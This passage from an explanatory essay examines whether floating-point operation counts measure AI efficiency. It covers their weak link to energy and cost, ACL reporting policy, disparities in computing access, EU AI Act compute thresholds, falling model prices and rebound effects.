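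Energy use was also far from proportional to FPO. The largest count was almost 300 times the smallest, while the highest energy use was only 22 times the lowest. If energy had risen in proportion to FPO from the smallest model, MobileNetV3-Small, ViT-B/16 would have used 41 kilowatt-hours instead of 3. The comparison covered seven models with one run of each, so adding a few more designs could easily change the correlation.

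Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues suspect that the correlation was low in the search for small classifiers because the networks were too small to keep the GPU, a powerful data-centre model, fully busy. Their seven best networks had between one and four convolutional layers, and their accuracy ranged from 47% to 76%, but the number of images they processed per joule differed by only 14%. Running time predicted energy much better than FPO did, with a correlation of 0.79. In a separate test on another GPU, the researchers lengthened a plain network from 1 layer to 30, ending with more than a billion parameters. FPO, time and energy all rose linearly with the number of layers.

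Barba Roque, Cruz and Panichella (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, studied what happens when developers use FPO as a target in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. An automated search designed the small models for two tasks, recognising duplicated code (clone detection) and predicting whether code contains a security flaw. FPO had a clear statistical link with energy on the security task but none on clone detection. One clone detector needed 0.2 billion operations and used 8,001 joules to process the test data, while another needed 2.4 billion operations and used 4,423 joules.

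FPO may still be relevant to clone detection despite the lack of a link here. The search had already selected efficient models, all with a single hidden layer, and relationships are harder to detect in such a uniform group. Among these models, energy was most strongly linked to the number of attention heads, the parallel parts of a language model's attention step. Changing the number of heads barely affects FPO if the model's width stays the same.

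Barba Roque and colleagues then repeated the search with predicted energy as the target instead of FPO. The median energy use of the clone detectors fell from 5,356 to 3,605 joules, although their median FPO rose. This is a saving of 33%, not the 39% the paper reports. On the security task, where FPO had worked reasonably well, median energy rose by about a third, but individual results varied so much that this may have been chance.

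### From time to money

Laboratories that rent processors usually pay by the hour, so the cost of a job depends on how long it takes. FPO puts a lower limit on that cost. If a job needs 10¹⁸ operations and a processor can perform at most 10¹⁴ per second, the job takes at least 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. At a third of top speed, the share that OpenAI assumed in its estimates, it takes 8.3 hours and costs three times as much. Idle cores, memory traffic and slow software all raise the cost above this minimum by an amount that FPO doesn't measure.

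In training runs by Cortes and colleagues, ConvNeXt-Tiny would have cost almost four times as much to train as ViT-B/32 at any fixed hourly price, although the two needed nearly the same number of operations. It would also have cost 17% more than ViT-B/16, which needed 3.8 times as many operations. For a laboratory that owned the GPUs and paid only for electricity, ViT-B/16 would have cost more than ConvNeXt-Tiny, because it used 17% more energy.

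## What have researchers and rule-makers done with the proposal?

Few papers reported an operation count when Schwartz and his co-authors made their proposal. Of the 100 papers from the 2019 NeurIPS conference that Henderson and colleagues sampled, 17 gave some measure of computational complexity. That category also included computing time and parameters, so fewer than 17 may have given FPO. Far more papers gave a running time, and 46 named their hardware.

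No later survey seems to have repeated this count for FPO. The nearest equivalent is a study of hardware reporting, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, in which Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 13,921 papers from three leading language conferences for the GPUs used in their experiments. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of papers that named a GPU model rose from about 30% to 57%, and the share that also gave the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%.

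Researchers have become much better at naming their hardware, but an FPO count leaves hardware out. These details also don't reveal how much computing a paper took, because eight GPUs may run for an hour or a month. Chen and colleagues checked 240 of the papers that reported GPUs and found a running time, a number of runs, a token count or anything similar in only 92 of them (38%). They looked only at the passages about GPUs and may have missed figures elsewhere. Only about half of all the papers name a GPU, so perhaps one in five gives any sign of how much computing it took. The figures also came in too many forms to convert into one unit.

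### Schwartz's later work on reporting

Schwartz tried to change reporting habits through the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP). Its executive committee appointed a working group that included Schwartz, Dodge and Smith. In November 2021 the group asked ACL members to comment on a draft policy for reducing the computation used in NLP (Arase, Blunsom and colleagues, 2021, *Efficient NLP policy document*).

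The policy came up again in June 2022 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, where Schwartz and Dodge had organised a week on efficiency with Iryna Gurevych and Emma Strubell. The seminar's report, by Dodge, Gurevych and colleagues, in *Efficient and Equitable Natural Language Processing in the Age of Deep Learning*, summarises the three recommendations:

- instructions on efficiency for authors and reviewers, with a question on the review form;
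- a permanent efficiency track at ACL conferences;
- badges to encourage researchers to submit their code and data.

Nothing in this summary obliges authors to count operations. The organisers of each conference could also ignore the policy, so Schwartz and the others discussed which changes would last. One participant had more faith in the ACL's shared reviewing system, because the executive committee controls it directly. A checklist had recently been added to that system, and one item is whether a paper states its computational budget. Dodge presented figures showing that papers with more items ticked were more likely to be accepted, and the participants took this as a sign that the checklist was improving research. It may only mean that careful researchers tick more boxes and also write better papers.

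A working group on benchmarking, which included Schwartz and Dodge, complained that NLP papers either left out efficiency or used measures that were hard to compare. *Green AI* had made the same complaint and proposed FPO as the remedy. The group's summary discusses shared tests on fixed hardware, with the MLPerf benchmarks as a good example, and doesn't mention FPO. Some participants feared that researchers would tune their models to the test. Efficiency Pentathlon, a test of this kind, followed in 2023.

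The participants also drafted *Efficient Methods for Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey with Schwartz as its last author. It restates the equation from *Green AI* but calls the three factors "non-exhaustive". It advises deciding first which resource matters and then looking for Pareto-optimal systems. A system is Pareto-optimal if no other system does at least as well with fewer resources. A small model of average quality and a large, better one can both be Pareto-optimal, and the choice between them depends on how the system will be used.

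The survey lists FPO, along with power consumption, as a frequently reported measure, but gives several reasons to distrust it. Different hardware may count different operations, and processors rarely run at full speed, so multiplying top speed by running time overstates the work done. Neither problem affects a count that researchers calculate from a model's design, as Schwartz and his co-authors had proposed. Even that count, however, leaves out every operation that doesn't involve decimal numbers, and it can fall while the use of another resource rises. For example, deleting scattered weights from a network removes many operations, but the computer may then need far more memory to record which weights are left.

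The survey concludes that efficiency "cannot be measured by a single metric". This is a change of position for Schwartz, who in 2019 had hoped for one standard measure, and it brings him close to what Dehghani and colleagues advised in 2021.

### Who has the computing power?

The ACL working group also collected evidence on access to computing, the worry that had led Dodge to the proposal. In July 2021 it surveyed 312 NLP researchers. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include Schwartz and Dodge, reports the results. The 229 people who answered the question about GPUs had about 11,200 between them. Fifteen people had 85.6% of these, while 87.8% of the respondents had 9.7%. More than half of those surveyed said that a lack of computing had stopped them from running an important experiment in the past year.

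The exact shares depend on a few answers, since one respondent with 3,000 GPUs accounts for more than a quarter of the total. But 62% of respondents had fewer than eight GPUs, and that figure doesn't depend on the largest answers. Researchers at large companies reported more GPUs than academics, but most differences between sectors were not statistically significant. GPU counts also varied widely within each sector, so a simple contrast between rich companies and poor universities would be misleading.

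Computing capacity is spread much more unequally across papers than citations are. Chen and colleagues measured each paper's capacity by multiplying the number of GPUs it used by their top speed. From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by this measure had 84–90% of the capacity but only 27–32% of the citations. After adjustment for topic, year and other factors, papers with ten times the capacity ranked about 3.5 percentage points higher in citations. This is mildly reassuring for researchers with few GPUs, but the data can't include papers that were never written because the experiments were too expensive.

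The cost of entry also depends heavily on the kind of model. *Compute and Competition in AI* (2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, compares training costs across scientific and commercial models. Some cost as little as a few thousand dollars to train and others a few tens of millions, while several of the best-known recent models cost more than $100 million. Dodge's estimate that perhaps 1% of researchers could afford the largest experiments may still be about right, but much useful work costs far less.

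### Operation counts in European law

Operation counts appear in law, though for a purpose that has little to do with efficiency. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, according to official guidelines reproduced by the news site PPC Land (2025). Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o is above that threshold.

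The European Commission uses a lower threshold to help decide which models count as general-purpose. Its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets this threshold at 10²³ operations, for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they explain how the Commission interprets the Act. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026.

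A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches 10²⁵ operations or the developer expects it to. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that the notification must include the estimated count and the method used to estimate it. This requirement is stricter than anything the ACL asked of its authors. The developer can contest the presumption that the model poses systemic risk.

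Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that when a developer derives a small model from a large one, the small model's count includes the operations used to make the large one. If a developer uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations on a large model and another 10²² to distill a small one from it, the small model's count is 5.01 × 10²⁴. It is therefore still a general-purpose model, even though the distillation alone is well below the 10²³ threshold. *Green AI* similarly noted that a finished model that needs little computation can hide a development process that needed a lot.

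Counting conventions matter more when a legal duty depends on the total. A training run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations is over the systemic-risk threshold, but a tool that counts each multiply-accumulate as one operation would report 8 × 10²⁴, making the run appear to be below it.

The Act treats a high count as a sign of capability, and therefore of possible danger, whereas Schwartz and his co-authors treated it as something to reduce. The two uses can conflict. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, they meet the goal of Green AI, but a model that would have taken 5 × 10²⁵ operations now takes 5 × 10²⁴ and no longer falls under the presumption.

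Sara Hooker, who was in the Dagstuhl benchmarking group, calls compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), because better data and training methods keep changing what a given amount of computing can achieve. Counts of training operations also leave out the computing a model uses when it answers, and loosely worded rules let developers manipulate the figure.

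### What is public about the leading models?

The notifications go to the Commission, not to readers of research papers. Hugging Face describes the companies that train the largest models as "notably secretive" about their costs, so outsiders have to estimate those costs. Epoch AI maintains a database of more than 3,200 AI systems that covers training operations, hardware and cost.

Outside estimates can be badly wrong. Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions from the search for a translation model called the Evolved Transformer, and compared them to the lifetime emissions of five cars. *Efficiency Is Not Enough*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, recounts that the original paper didn't report the emissions, so Strubell and colleagues had to estimate several quantities. Three years later, Patterson and colleagues argued that the result was about 88 times too high. Some of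 the estimated quantities concerned the computation and others the data centre, so an FPO count in the original paper would have prevented only part of the error.

Prices are easier to find than operation counts, and analysts increasingly compare models by the price of completing a task. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the drop at roughly 725-fold.

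That example is far from typical, since a 13-fold annual fall comes to about 47-fold over 18 months. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. It also cites earlier work in which the annual fall was about 24-fold on one mathematics benchmark and threefold on another.

Price per task resembles the "price tag" that *Green AI* called for in its 2019 abstract. It reflects memory traffic, idle processors and long answers, and a customer can work it out without knowing the model's design. But a price may fall because the seller bought newer chips or accepted a smaller profit, and outsiders can't tell whether the model itself has improved. Schwartz and his co-authors chose FPO to compare models independently of the hardware. The price of an answer also doesn't show what the developer spent on training.

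Analysts have begun to consider more than arithmetic speed even when comparing chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index from November 2026 that covers memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

### Does cheaper computation reduce emissions?

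When computation becomes more efficient, people may use more of it. This rebound effect, or Jevons paradox, can cancel the savings or even increase total use. *Efficiency Is Not Enough* gives the example of a researcher who makes a model faster to train and then trains it for longer, on more data and with more hyperparameter settings.

Suppose, using the *Green AI* equation, that the researcher cuts the operations per example (E) by 90%, doubles the data (D) and tries 100 settings instead of 10 (H). The total number of operations is then 0.1 × 2 × 10 = 2 times what it was before, but a paper that reported only the operations per example would show a tenfold improvement. Schwartz and his co-authors can answer this version of the objection because they asked for the total across all the tuning experiments, which would show the increase.

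They have no such answer for the use of finished models, which their equation leaves out. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a period in which the price of a given benchmark score was falling fast. These figures show that total spending can rise while the cost of each result falls steeply, which an FPO count in a research paper would not reveal. They don't prove a rebound, because spending isn't the same as emissions and much of the growth surely comes from models that can do things their predecessors couldn't.

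Reporting floating-point operations also wouldn't reveal the emissions from making the hardware. For BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, *Efficiency Is Not Enough* cites an estimate that these came to 11.2 tonnes, or 22% of the emissions from training. The article supports work on efficiency but warns against equating it with sustainability. Schwartz has accepted much of this, since the survey he co-wrote in 2022 says that greater efficiency doesn't guarantee lower consumption and mentions Jevons' paradox.

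The objection is weaker against the argument for wider access. If a student can run an experiment that only a large company could afford before, the extra computing is what Dodge was hoping for, even if it adds to emissions. Lowering emissions would require some limit on total computing, which Schwartz and his co-authors never proposed.
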